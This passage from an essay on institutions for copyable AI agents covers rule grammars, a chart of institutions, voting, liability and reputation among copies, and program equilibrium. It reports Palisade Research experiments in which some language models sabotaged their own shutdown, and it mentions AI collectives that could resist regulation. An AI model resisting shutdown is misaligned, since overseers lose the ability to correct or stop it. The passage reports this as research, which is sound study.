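| Information | who can or must tell whom what | the group announces offences in public | anyone can tell anyone anything |
| Payoff | the costs and benefits of actions and results | offenders pay a penalty | people keep whatever they can take and defend |
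| Scope | which results people may bring about | nobody may grow thirsty crops | people can bring about any result they are able to |

Ostrom and another political scientist, Sue Crawford, also published a five-part grammar for single rules in 1995. Suppose a village decides that when the turn to draw water passes from one farmer to the next, both must be present or pay a penalty. The grammar breaks this rule down as follows.

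- Attributes (whom the rule covers): the two farmers whose turns meet.
- Deontic (must, may or must not): must.
- Aim (the action or result): be present.
- Conditions (when and where): when the turn passes from one to the other.
- Or else (the sanction): pay a penalty.

Without the penalty, the statement is a norm. If the "must" is also removed, it only describes a strategy that the farmers share. On this view, a rule needs someone to monitor it and some sanction for breaking it, so a law that everyone ignores, like the old French ban on women's trousers, isn't a rule.

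### How combinations multiply

Even a few options for each type of rule produce a large number of institutions. Five options for each of the seven types give 5^7 = 78,125 combinations. (*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) misprints the total as 75,525.) Real communities have more options than that. Ostrom and colleagues found 27 boundary rules in use around the world. They also found eight formulas for sharing out a resource and 14 grounds for assigning the shares, such as a lottery or past use, which would give up to 112 choice rules. These two types alone would allow up to 27 × 112 = 3,024 pairs if each community used only one rule of each type, and many use several.

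The number of possible contracts grows in the same way. *Institutions under composition* (Tan, 2022) models the alternative versions of each clause in a typical sale-of-goods contract as small games that fit together. These games combine into nearly a million complete contracts. Tan proposes comparing the contracts by length and by how far they favour the buyer or the seller.

Nobody could analyse all these combinations, so communities experiment with a few rules at a time. Ostrom and Basurto illustrate this with an imaginary village of 14 farmers and a list of 21 possible prescriptions, three for each type of rule. Each prescription can be absent, a norm, or a rule that requires, permits or forbids something, which gives 5^21 configurations, or about 480 trillion. The village starts with no prescriptions and adopts three norms. When a newcomer takes too much water, the farmers turn one norm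 into a rule and add three more rules. Later they give a powerful farmer a fixed share of the water, and finally they restrict the canal to local landowners and forbid thirsty crops. By then the village has tried five of these configurations, changing two to four prescriptions each time.

These totals are a poor measure of how many institutions are possible, because they depend on how finely one divides the options. Ten options per type instead of five would give 128 times as many combinations. The totals also include incoherent combinations, such as one in which farmers each take the whole flow in turn and also divide it among themselves at all times.

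A chart is more useful for finding gaps that need an explanation. Fishery economists most often recommend catch quotas, but Ostrom reports that no group used them in a study of 33 fishing groups or in another of 30 traditional fishing societies. All 33 groups instead assigned fishers to particular places. To set a quota, a community has to know roughly how many fish there are, which is hard to measure. Fishers do know where fish breed, and they can see when a boat is in the wrong place. Communities assign fixed quantities more often in forests, where both the supply and what people take are easier to measure. The gap therefore seems to reflect what fishers can measure, and agents with cheap, accurate sensors might fill it.

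We cannot tell from coordinates alone which institutions will work. Ostrom's group found no particular rule that was reliably associated with good results, although communities without any boundary rules or any choice rules tended to do badly. Closing a breeding ground to fishing may protect one fishery but not another, depending on how the fish spread.

### A chart for artificial agents

Ostrom meant her types for people, and someone applying them to a canal can assume that each farmer is one person. In November 2026, Gurney and Morstatter proposed a chart for agents that can be copied or that exist for only one task. The chart has nine coordinates, which the table illustrates with a contract for a $100 audit.

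| Coordinate | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | which roles exist and who fills them when | one client and one auditor |
| Rights and duties | who has which claims, duties, powers and protections | the auditor owes a report and the client owes $100 for it |
| Allocation | what determines who gets what, and who can make it binding | the client must hire the lowest bidder |
| Information | what reaches whom, by what route and with what force | a signed report counts as delivery, a draft does not |
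| Time | order, deadlines, duration and expiry | the report is due on Friday |
| State | which facts last, change or disappear | the auditor stays liable for errors for two years |
| Process | who can start, block, check or contest a step | the client can reject a faulty report |
| Value | the units people use to compare and settle claims | dollars |
| Outside recognition | how the institution connects to others | a court will enforce the contract |

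Rights and duties have their own coordinate because two institutions can use the same messages and choose a winner in the same way but differ in who owns the result. The information coordinate includes a message's force, meaning the kind of act it performs, because the same words could be a bid, a licence or a rumour.

Raup's entries were numbers, so researchers can measure the area that ammonoids filled on a plot of W against D. Most entries on Gurney and Morstatter's chart are sets, relations or graphs. The chart has no such areas or distances, so nobody can use it to calculate what fraction of possible institutions people have tried.

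The chart also leaves out the agents themselves. Gurney and Morstatter write the behaviour that results from running an institution as

B = Run(L, C, Π, ξ),

where L is the institution's location on the chart, C the capacities of the agents and their surroundings, Π the agents' aims, beliefs and ways of deciding, and ξ chance events. Whether an institution is coherent depends on L alone, and whether it is implementable depends on L and C. To judge whether it is viable, one has to apply a test to the behaviour B. Keeping these apart makes it possible to ask how the same institution would work for different agents.

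### Gift, barter and sale

Familiar institutions often differ on only one or two coordinates. If Ann gives Ben a bicycle, he owns it and owes nothing. If they barter the bicycle for a guitar, each has to hand something over only if the other does, so their rights and duties change. If Ben instead pays $80, the value coordinate changes as well, because money gives them a common unit for comparing the bicycle with other goods and for settling debts. A sealed-bid auction and an open one can differ only in information.

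One of Gurney and Morstatter's tests for an economic institution is whether each side's transfer depends on the other's, as in barter and sale. Another is whether binding accounts are kept in a common unit. An ordinary gift passes neither test, but Gurney and Morstatter treat such cases as unresolved because the tests are only meant to pick out clear examples.

The name of an institution covers a region of this chart. Some features are required, some are ruled out and others can vary. An auction must use bids to decide who gets something, but the bids can be open or sealed, and in money or hours of work. Regions can overlap or lie inside one another. For example, auctions overlap with monetary sales, since an auction for money is both, but an auction with bids in hours of work is not a monetary sale, and a sale at a fixed price is not an auction.

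Anything outside all the named regions may be a new institution. Whether it counts as new depends on the list of names, since a licence would look new to someone whose list left out licences.

### One copied skill under three institutions

Gurney and Morstatter tested their chart with a simulation in which the same copied skill operates under three institutions. Sixteen founding providers can plan routes, and each one's planner has an exact copy. Eight requesters post 64 route-planning tasks and set aside the payment for each in advance. The tasks must share four slots of computing power.

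The three institutions differ in how they treat a copy.

| When a copied planner does a task | New supplier | Licensed tool | Heir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the copied skill? | the copy | the original provider | the copy |
| Who owes the work? | the copy | a temporary executor | the original and its copy, jointly |
| Who is paid? | the copy | the original provider | whichever of them does the work |
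| Participants at the end | 40 | 24 | 40 |

Under the first institution, each copy becomes a participant, so there are 40 in total: sixteen founders, sixteen copies and eight requesters. Under the second, copying creates no new participant. A temporary executor carries out each task and then disappears, so the run uses 64 executors, none of which has an account. Under the third, each copy inherits its source's standing commitment but not its money or its later history. The source and the copy share a single duty for each task, and the duty ends for both when either finishes the task.

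All 64 tasks succeeded under each of the three institutions, with identical planners, routes, amounts of search, checks and completion times. Someone who saw only this technical record could not tell which institution was in force. The institutions differ in who owns, owes and is paid, but a count based on the routes that agents plan would treat them as one. The records match because all three institutions ran the same tasks on the same underlying program, so the match is not a discovery about how agents behave.

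Gurney and Morstatter state that the simulation provides no evidence about efficiency, incentives, equilibrium or realism. No task failed and every founder started with an empty account, so it never mattered that heirs share duties or that they don't inherit money. If a task failed, the client could pursue the copy under the first institution, and both the original and the copy under the third. Under the second, an executor with no money that is about to disappear would owe the work, so the client would need some further claim against the original provider.

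They also looked for precedents for the third institution in service contracts, licensing, agency, group commitments and the law on dividing companies. They found precedents for its parts but not for the whole, so they call it only a candidate for an institution outside the named families.

### Searching a chart and adding to it

Gurney and Morstatter distinguish two ways of finding new institutions. One is to search the chart for unfamiliar combinations of existing coordinates, as with the heir institution. The other is to add a coordinate, which is necessary when two institutions differ in an important way but match on every existing one.

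Biologists have had to add a coordinate to describe some shells. In Raup's model, the tube widens in proportion to its length, like a cone. *A universal power law for modelling the growth and form of teeth* reports that the shells of a nautilus, a sea snail and other molluscs instead widen in proportion to a power of their length, with exponents between 0.37 and 0.88. No values of Raup's four parameters produce these shapes, so the model needs the exponent as a fifth.

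It is harder to prove that a coordinate is missing from a chart of institutions. Suppose an agent agrees to a price and its operator then restores it to an earlier state. The client has a record of a debt, but the agent has no record of a deal. One could add a coordinate for whose version of the past counts, or write a longer entry under "state". An entry can be as complicated as one likes, so it isn't obvious which is right. Gurney and Morstatter leave rollback and merging as open questions. They recommend that researchers who change the chart report their results on both the old and new versions, so that changes don't go unnoticed.

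A more basic objection is that a chart based on human institutions cannot measure the possibilities outside them. For example, *The Challenge of Artificial Socio-Cognitive Systems*, by Noriega, Padget and colleagues, presents an earlier framework for systems in which people and software interact. It assumes that the system has no access to the participants' internal states. This assumption is reasonable for people, but it excludes institutions that work by reading their members' code.

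Gurney and Morstatter accept that their chart comes from institutions that people have named and studied, and they expect it to be wrong in many ways. But they argue that familiar coordinates can still combine in unfamiliar ways, and that researchers can revise the chart when agents reveal a difference it cannot represent. Biologists are often in a similar position, because most of their charts, unlike Raup's, come from measured specimens rather than a theory of growth.

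This reply is stronger for positive results than for negative ones. If researchers find viable institutions on the chart outside every named family, that is evidence that the range is wide, and any missing coordinates could only widen it. If the search keeps leading back to named families, Gurney and Morstatter would take that as evidence that human economic institutions have deeper causes than human limitations, but a chart that lacked the right coordinates could produce the same result.

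Repeating the search on a chart with different origins would help check a negative result. Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* describes an agent by how independently it performs eight functions, such as planning, memory and execution. Six more coordinates describe its access to law, finance, digital services, physical infrastructure, scarce resources and the labour market. The new-supplier and heir institutions would probably occupy the same point on this chart, because the copies in both are equally independent and can own, owe and be paid. The chart would therefore miss a distinction that Gurney and Morstatter's shows, though it may show others that are absent from theirs. The case for a narrow range would be stronger if searches on several such charts found only the same families.

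## Agents that can be copied, divided and merged

The main argument for a wide range of institutions is that human institutions respond to human limits, such as having one body and a poor memory, and artificial agents have different limits, so different institutions would work for them. Gurney and Morstatter similarly argue that an ordinary service contract suits people because people last a long time and are hard to replicate and check.

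The safest premise is that agents have different limits from humans, since operators already copy and divide them. Only some institutions exist because of specifically human limits. A rule for sharing scarce water, for example, deals with a limit that any agent might face. The conclusion that new capacities make new institutions possible needs the most care, because a new capacity may only break an existing institution or make it unnecessary. Copying need not reduce the number of institutions that agents could implement, since in principle they could all choose not to copy themselves. But it can reduce the number that are viable, because a single agent that makes copies can spoil an arrangement for everyone.

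### One agent, one vote

Suppose 100 agents share a budget and vote on how to spend it. Sixty prefer plan A and forty prefer plan B. Before the vote, one supporter of B makes 21 copies of itself, and B wins 61 to 60. If each copy costs $2 to run until the vote is over, the win costs $42. The supporters of A can respond by making their own copies, and then the outcome depends on how much each side spends on copies.

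In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect societies to change their constitutions to prevent such contests, for example by making a creator share its vote with its copies. The table compares this rule with some alternatives. In the last row, each original supporter of B owns two units of computing power and each supporter of A owns one.

| Who has how many votes | For A | For B |
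|---|---|---|
| Every agent has one | 60 | 61 |
| A creator shares one with its copies | 60 | 40 |
| Agents that existed when the vote was announced have one | 60 | 40 |
| Owners have one per unit of computing power | 60 | 80 |

Each rule for allocating votes among copies has a drawback. If an agent and its 21 copies share one vote, each still has only 1/22 of a vote after they have lived apart for years and come to disagree, whereas human children get a full vote when they grow up. A cut-off date that excludes copies made after a vote is announced only works once, because those copies will already exist when the next vote is announced. Allocating votes by computing power favours the rich, who can buy more of it.

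Merging causes the opposite problem. Two agents that merge under "one agent, one vote" lose a vote, so they would put off merging until after the election. For splitting and merging to leave the result unchanged, votes must be tied to something that agents can divide and pool but not multiply, such as company shares. Shareholders have long voted this way, so the solution is a familiar institution, although it differs from the one people use to elect parliaments.

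Equal payments fail in a similar way. Suppose a state divides $1 million a month equally among 1,000 people, then admits 100 digital minds whose number doubles every month. Within ten months, the monthly payment falls from $1,000 to less than $10 each. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste. They expect that states would then limit births, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond for each child's support. They argue that if such a limit would be fair to humans with this ability, a similar one may be fair to digital minds.

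### Punishment and reputation

A penalty deters an offence if whoever would gain from the offence also cares about the penalty. Arbel and colleagues illustrate how this can fail with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty. If both are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty stays free. Courts would need to treat indifferent twins as two agents and devoted twins as one. In a similar case in Brazil, a court ordered two identical twins to both pay child support because a DNA test could not show which was the father and neither would admit it.

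Suppose ten copies share a goal, and one commits a fraud that raises $1,000 for that goal. Deleting the culprit costs the group only the few dollars it takes to make another copy. A fine on their common funds works better. If courts catch half of all frauds and the group keeps the $1,000 even when caught, the fine has to be more than $2,000 to make fraud unprofitable on average. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) likewise suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that when members will sacrifice themselves for a group, sanctions may have to target the group's goals or whoever created the members.

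Copies of an agent do not always want the same outcome. Some goals are indexical, meaning they refer to the agent who has them. A runner who wants to win a race is not satisfied when her twin wins it. Copies of an agent with such a goal are rivals, while copies that all want a certain patient to recover are allies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which some language models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. They did so more often after reading that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This suggests that the existence of other copies affects how some models behave, though the warning may also have made the shutdown more noticeable.

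Copying also undermines reputation. Suppose a good reputation is worth $50 in future trade and cheating once brings in $20. A trader with only one reputation has no reason to cheat. But if each copy of an agent inherits its good reputation as a separate record, the agent can make ten copies, have each cheat once, and delete them. It collects $200, less the cost of the copies, and keeps its own good reputation. If all eleven agents share one reputation instead, a $20 fraud puts $550 of future trade at risk.

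Bostrom and Shulman defend holding copies responsible for each other's actions by comparing copies to the stages of a person's life. We hold people responsible for what they did decades ago, and two copies may have more in common than a person does with their much younger self. The drawback is that if one copy is hacked, the others can be ruined by being held responsible for what it does.

An agent's lifespan can also affect whether cooperation lasts. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model in which players can tamper with the records of their past behaviour. In this model, cooperation always breaks down if the players are long-lived but sometimes survives if they have medium lifespans. Operators can set an agent's lifespan, so they may be able to choose one that suits the reputation system.

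### Wages, inheritance and contracts

An employer who wants a second good human accountant has to find and train one, which helps keep wages up. If a software accountant earns $50 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run, its owner gains by adding copies until the wage falls close to $2, unless something restrains competition among the copies. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such a wage could be too low for a human to live on.

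A worker that is itself valuable software could also sell a copy of itself to a rival firm, and its developer might then never recover the cost of training it. Bostrom and Shulman think societies may have to restrict such sales. Human employment contracts protect trade secrets, but they have not needed a rule against this because people can't copy themselves.

Inheritance depends on death, which fixes when property passes to the heirs and when creditors can claim on the estate. An agent, however, can have successors while it is still running. If the successors took its money but not its debts, an agent that owed $1,000 could escape the debt by copying itself, handing over its money and shutting down. If every copy separately owed the full $1,000, the creditor could collect it several times. The heir institution in Gurney and Morstatter's simulation avoids both problems because copies receive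 none of the money and share a single duty.

Contracts run into problems sooner because they name a party, and after that party is copied, two agents may match the name, as in the $100 audit.

### Money as memory

There is a proof that a single capacity would make money unnecessary. *The Technological Role of Fiat Money* (Kocherlakota, 1998) introduces the idea with three people. John has apples and wants bananas, Paul wants apples but has no bananas, and George has bananas. With money, Paul can pay John for the apples, and John can spend it on George's bananas.

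The exchange can also work without money if everyone knows who has given what to whom. John gives Paul the apples as a gift. George knows this and gives John bananas, which he would not have done if John had kept the apples. George benefits too, because his gift entitles him to something from others later.

| | John | Paul | George |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After John gives Paul apples | 1 | 0 | 0 |
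| After George gives John bananas | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers could be coins in three pockets or a tally that all three remember.

Kocherlakota (1996), in *Money is memory*, proves more generally that any allocation of goods that is feasible with money is also feasible with memory, for a large class of economies in which nobody can commit to future actions. Money here is an object in fixed supply that is useless in itself, and memory is knowledge of the full history of everyone an agent has dealt with, directly or indirectly.

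Memory allows every allocation that money does. In an equilibrium with money, each person's coins can be replaced with an imaginary balance that rises when they give and falls when they receive. Everyone makes a gift exactly when they would have made a sale, so someone who refuses to give ends up as badly off as someone who refused to sell and had no coins. This requires no courts or other new means of enforcement. In some economies, memory also allows allocations that money does not.

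Kocherlakota also describes an exception for cases where people have lasting private characteristics. An insurer that knows every medicine a customer has bought may infer an inherited risk of heart disease and refuse to insure them. Paying in coins reveals much less, so the customer may be better off with money. Artificial agents with a complete shared record could have the same reason to keep some payments anonymous.

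The theorem also assumes that each person remains one person. Suppose someone copies John just after he gives away the apples. Both Johns remember the gift, but George owes only one lot of bananas. If Paul had paid with a coin, only one John would have it. Perfect memory thus removes the need for money among agents that are never copied, but agents that can be copied have a reason to keep using it. The example supports the premise that some institutions compensate for a limit on their members. It gives weaker support to the claim that the range of possible institutions is wide, because the gift economy does the same job as the money it replaces.

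### Copied managers and the size of firms

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy every piece of work on a market. He answered that markets are costly to use. Buyers have to discover prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange, and they often can't specify in advance what they will need. An employee instead signs one contract and agrees to follow instructions within limits.

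Coase gave several possible reasons why one giant firm does not produce everything. Each extra transaction may be harder to organise than the last, and managers with more to oversee may use resources less well. Labour and other inputs may also cost a large firm more, for instance because people prefer to run their own small business. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction costs as much inside it as on the market or in another firm.

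Suppose a transaction costs $10 to arrange on the market, and the nth transaction inside a firm costs n cents. The firm stops growing at 1,000 transactions. If copied managers halve the internal costs, it stops at 2,000. But if agents also halve the cost of using the market, to $5, the firm stops at 1,000 again. Coase made this point about the telephone, which would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets by more than the cost of organising.

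Hadfield and Koh think the limits on firms may be specific to humans. People communicate slowly and mostly dislike work, whereas agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try to design them not to shirk. A firm can also copy an improvement in one agent to the others. They cite a model in which falling costs of organisation suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms that span many industries.

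The argument is weakest where it assumes that copied managers share the firm's aims. Hadfield and Koh themselves stress that developers cannot be sure what their agents are optimising for, so firms might still have to pay for supervision. Copies can also come into conflict when their instructions differ. Arbel and colleagues imagine one copy told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen. The copy that controls the budget might at first let the other only look up the price of a car to the airport, then widen its permissions as trust grew, much as human founders do with new employees.

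Copied managers also make the same mistakes. If three people check a document independently and each overlooks 10% of errors, one error in 1,000 gets past all three. Three identical checkers that always overlook the same errors would let through 100 in 1,000. So a firm run by copies might be easy to coordinate but still need outsiders to find its errors.

### Groups of copies and agents in parts

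Bostrom and Shulman consider organisations whose members care only about a common goal. Such a "superorganism" could spread over several countries, so that no single state could stop it, and could accept losing members as long as the organisation recovered. They give campaign finance law as an example of human law based on the assumption that large groups coordinate badly. They also warn that better coordination inside companies could help them form cartels and resist regulation.

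Bostrom and Shulman's most original proposal is a digital inspector that forgets what it has seen, for which they cite earlier work by Shulman and by the economist Robin Hanson. A state might want to check a private computer for crimes without learning the owner's legitimate secrets. It could send in a digital mind with full access, which would report whether it had found a crime and then discard its memory of the search. Human inspectors can't choose to forget what they saw, even if they promise to keep it secret. The owner would still need to know that the report contained no hidden information and that nobody had kept a copy of the inspector with its memory intact. Publishing the inspector's code could help with the first problem, if the published code was the code that ran.

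An agent can also be spread over several systems. One may hold its goals, another its memory and knowledge of the situation, a third may make plans, and a fourth may carry them out. These four parts can be grouped into systems in 15 ways, one of which matches a person working alone, with all four parts together.

Human institutions approximate some ways of dividing an agent. An executor plans and acts on the wishes of someone who has died, and a company's board makes plans that employees carry out. With software, however, different owners can supply the parts, and an operator can copy or replace one part without changing the others. If a harmful action results from one firm's instructions, another's memory store and a third's model, each firm can plausibly blame the other two. It is also unclear which part should keep a licence or a reputation when the rest are replaced.

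### Corporations as precedents

Sceptics can reply that human law already deals with parties that merge, divide and have no natural lifespan. A corporation can outlive its founders and replace all its staff while remaining the same legal person. Courts can hold it responsible for wrongdoing even if nobody can tell which employee was at fault. Gurney and Morstatter cite a Delaware statute on the rights and liabilities of companies after a merger and a Kansas statute on dividing a limited liability company. Lawmakers could start from rules like these to decide who takes over an agent's debts if it merges with another.

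Corporations are less useful as a precedent for copying. A firm with 100 employees that splits in two has to divide them, perhaps 60 and 40, but when an agent with 100 skills copies itself, both agents have all 100. Setting up a company also takes effort, and Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting another instance of a language model is millions of times easier.

Companies also have people inside them. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, and courts can punish an employee as well as the employer. Arbel and colleagues imagine a murderous rampage by a Walmart employee for which courts could hold only Walmart liable. Often the company could not have foreseen or prevented such a crime, while the employee could have chosen not to commit it. Courts would face the same problem with software agents if they could hold only the owners liable.

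### How courts could count AI agents

States have had trouble identifying people too. Hadfield and Koh note that the Qin state in ancient China imposed surnames so that it could tax and conscript people, and that Athenians had to be registered as citizens before they could own land or use the courts. A person's lasting legal identity is therefore partly the product of institutions, which suggests that states could create something similar for software. Hadfield and Koh discuss registering each agent to a person or firm that is responsible for it, or giving agents legal personality and assets that a court can seize.

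Arbel and colleagues develop the second idea. They imagine a home assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and consults models from other companies. In the process, an agent connects the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. There are at least 18 agents if we count running programs, but far fewer if we count models. A court could not work out whom to hold responsible from either number.

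On their account, courts need two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity links an action to a human, such as the agent's owner. "Thick" identity picks out a lasting group of AI systems with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision. Thin identity is not enough when the owner is bankrupt, abroad or unable to foresee what the agent would do.

One proposal is a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", owned by identifiable people and run by AI systems. It can hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. The system that holds the A-corp's digital key controls it and can issue narrower permissions, which might let one copy inspect the network and another spend up to $100. Whatever a system does with such a permission is legally the A-corp's act, and investigators can trace the permission back to the key.

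Courts would then count A-corps and ignore how many copies run inside them. If the auditor and its copy both belong to the A-corp that signed the contract, that A-corp owes the company one audit and the company pays one fee. If the operator has set up a separate A-corp for the copy, the copy owes nothing.

This lets courts count A-corps, but penalties will deter only if each A-corp behaves like a single agent. Arbel and colleagues expect it would, because AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal. A system that gave the key to another with different aims could lose everything the A-corp owned, so it would share control only with systems it trusted. A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources and disappear. This prediction assumes that the systems plan well and can't easily get resources elsewhere, for example by stealing computing power.

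Owners might also abuse the form by giving a risky job to an A-corp with $10 in assets. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding each A-corp costs money, and that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital for its activities. They favour limited liability as the starting point but would accept stricter rules if experience showed they were needed.

The proposal puts a stable legal wrapper around agents that multiply, whereas the heir institution builds copying into its rules. If the wrapper worked, much of contract and company law could apply to artificial agents with few changes. This is a good argument for the narrow answer, because many institutions need a single, lasting party but don't need it to be single and lasting by nature.

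### What stays scarce

Besides computing power, Gurney and Morstatter list time, access and verification as things that can stay scarce after copying. Extra copies don't save time when each step of a task depends on the one before. An owner can run a single copy faster, but Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by Hanson that doubling its speed takes nearly twice the hardware.

Access includes permissions, such as a licence to run dangerous machinery or the right to use a trademark. A copy of an agent may know how to run the machinery but lack the licence. A client who can verify only ten audits a day gains little from receiving a thousand. Copies of the auditor are poor checkers because they miss the same errors.

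Agents would need some way to decide who gets these things, and people already use prices, queues, permits and inspections to do that. Copying does not make any of these methods unworkable, but it may change what they are mostly used for. A company that now spends most of its audit budget on the auditor's hours might instead spend most of it finding someone independent to check the result.

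## Agents that can read one another's code

A client could skip some of the checking if they could read an auditor's program and see what it would do. Agents could read each other's programs for the same reason. To see what reading programs adds, we start with agents that observe only each other's past behaviour.

### What patient agents can sustain

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents defect and get 1 point each, though they would get 3 each by cooperating. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Agents that expect to meet again can do better, and a result called the folk theorem describes how much better.

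Payoffs are feasible if the players can get them on average through some mixture of moves. A player's floor is the lowest average payoff that the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. By the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its floor result from some equilibrium.

We can plot each pair of average payoffs as a point, with agent A's payoff on the horizontal axis and agent B's on the vertical. The four possible results of a round are (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1), and the feasible payoffs fill the four-sided figure with those corners. Each agent can guarantee itself at least 1 by always defecting. Removing every point where either agent gets less than 1 leaves a kite with corners at (1, 1), (3, 3), (4⅓, 1) and (1, 4⅓).

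The point (3.5, 2.25) lies on the edge of this kite. The agents can reach it by repeating a cycle of four rounds in which both cooperate for the first three, then A defects while B cooperates. A then averages ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 5 = 3.5, and B averages ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 0 = 2.25. If either departs from the cycle, both defect from then on.

B accepts this unequal deal because 2.25 is still better than 1. B is most tempted to break it in the third round, when B could defect to get 5 points instead of 3 and avoid the bad round that comes next. If there is always a 75% chance of another round, B can expect about 8.7 points from the third round on by keeping to the cycle and 8 by defecting. If the chance is below about 71%, B does better by defecting and the deal collapses.

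A similar arrangement exists for every other point inside the kite, so patient agents can sustain infinitely many divisions of the gains. If an institution only has to be an equilibrium to count as viable, very little is ruled out when dealings are repeated. But an agent that exists for one small job has no later rounds to lose, so the folk theorem does not apply to it.

### Cooperation in a single round

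*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that even agents that meet only once can cooperate if they act through programs that read each other's code. Each player submits a program to a computer, which runs all the programs and lets each one read the others' text. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Tennenholtz built on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both instructions and a file that other programs can read.

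One such program cooperates if the other player's program has exactly the same text as its own, and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit it, both cooperate and get 3 points. If A submits anything else, B's program defects, and A gets 1 point by defecting or 0 by cooperating. The same is true for B, so neither player gains by switching programs, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in a single round. B doesn't need a later round to punish A, because B's program responds to A's program rather than to A's past moves.

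The players can also reach the lopsided deal in one round. Both submit a program that, if the two texts match, cooperates with probability ¾ when it plays for A and always cooperates when it plays for B. The expected payoffs are then 3.5 for A and 2.25 for B.

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such programs. For any number of players, the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible payoffs that give every player at least its floor. With three or more players, the program has to contain a separate punishment for each player who might deviate. "Feasible" is slightly narrower here because the programs choose their moves independently, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the equilibrium payoffs form the same kite.

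Comparing texts is a fragile way to cooperate. If B's programmer renames a variable or adds a comment, the two programs defect against each other even though they follow the same rule. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls the program "a poor citizen" because it does not cooperate with an equivalent program in another format or language. If two communities each wrote their own version, programs would cooperate within each community but never across the two.

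One advantage of exact matching is that two agents could check that the billions of numbers in their models are identical without anyone knowing what the numbers mean. Because the models must be identical, the method is better suited to copies of one agent than to strangers.

### Programs that look for proofs

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program that searches all mathematical proofs up to a certain length for one showing that its opponent will cooperate. The program cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

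When two of these programs meet, they cooperate, provided that the limit on the length of proofs is high enough. This isn't obvious, because each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, which is waiting for a proof about the first. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the search for a proof would fail and both programs would defect. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. The argument that they do runs as follows.

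1. If a short enough proof of S exists, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates. Both will then cooperate, which makes S true.
2. The programs can prove step 1 themselves, because it follows from their code.
3. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb states that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S.
4. So S has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

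Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of the proof, so Critch and colleagues use a version for proofs of bounded length.

They also examine a friendlier-looking program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, because the same argument applies if S is the statement that both defect. Each program finds a proof that both will defect, and so it defects. Two rules that differ only in what an agent does when it is unsure can therefore have opposite results, and here the harsher-looking rule produces cooperation.

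The harsher program also never cooperates with an opponent that defects, as long as its proof system proves only true statements. It can cooperate with programs written quite differently from itself, if their cooperation is easy enough to prove.

It is less clear how practical this is. According to Levine, how long a proof two such programs would need is an open problem. The time it takes to search through every possible proof grows exponentially with the limit on proof length, though Critch and colleagues point out that the programs could start with a proof someone has already found. A harder problem is that most current agents run on large neural networks, and it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a network will do.

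### Programs that run each other

A program can predict what its opponent will do by running it, instead of by proving what it will do. But if each program starts by running the other, neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that, with some small probability, cooperates without running its opponent, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its move.

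Suppose the small probability is 5%. When two of these programs meet, A's program usually runs B's, which usually runs A's, and so on. After 19 simulations on average, one program cooperates without simulating the other. The program that was running it copies that move, as does every program back up the chain, so both agents cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets 5 points in 5% of cases and 1 point in the rest, or 1.2 on average, which is less than the 3 points it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

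Simulation works on programs that nobody can interpret, and it treats programs the same if they behave the same. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains why it doesn't extend easily to three players. If each program ran both of the others, each simulation would start an average of 1.9 more, and each program would have only about a 5% chance of ever finishing.

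In their solution, each program draws a random number of steps and then runs the others as if they had drawn fewer. If all the programs draw from the same public sequence of random numbers, the simulations end together and resemble the rounds of a repeated game. Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its floor.

Without shared random numbers, simulation misses some equilibria that exact matching can reach. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14 and leave the cooperators with nothing. The other two can prevent this if they each hire a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9, but a single lawyer has no effect.

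The threat of 9 pieces would deter a defector if both other pirates were sure to carry it out. But when the programs draw their random numbers independently, one may detect a planned defection while the other misses it. Suppose a pirate defects three quarters of the time, and each of the others independently hires a lawyer three quarters of the time. Both hire lawyers in only 9 of 16 cases, so the defector averages 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others instead punish by defecting themselves, the first pirate in line for the gold still averages 10.66.

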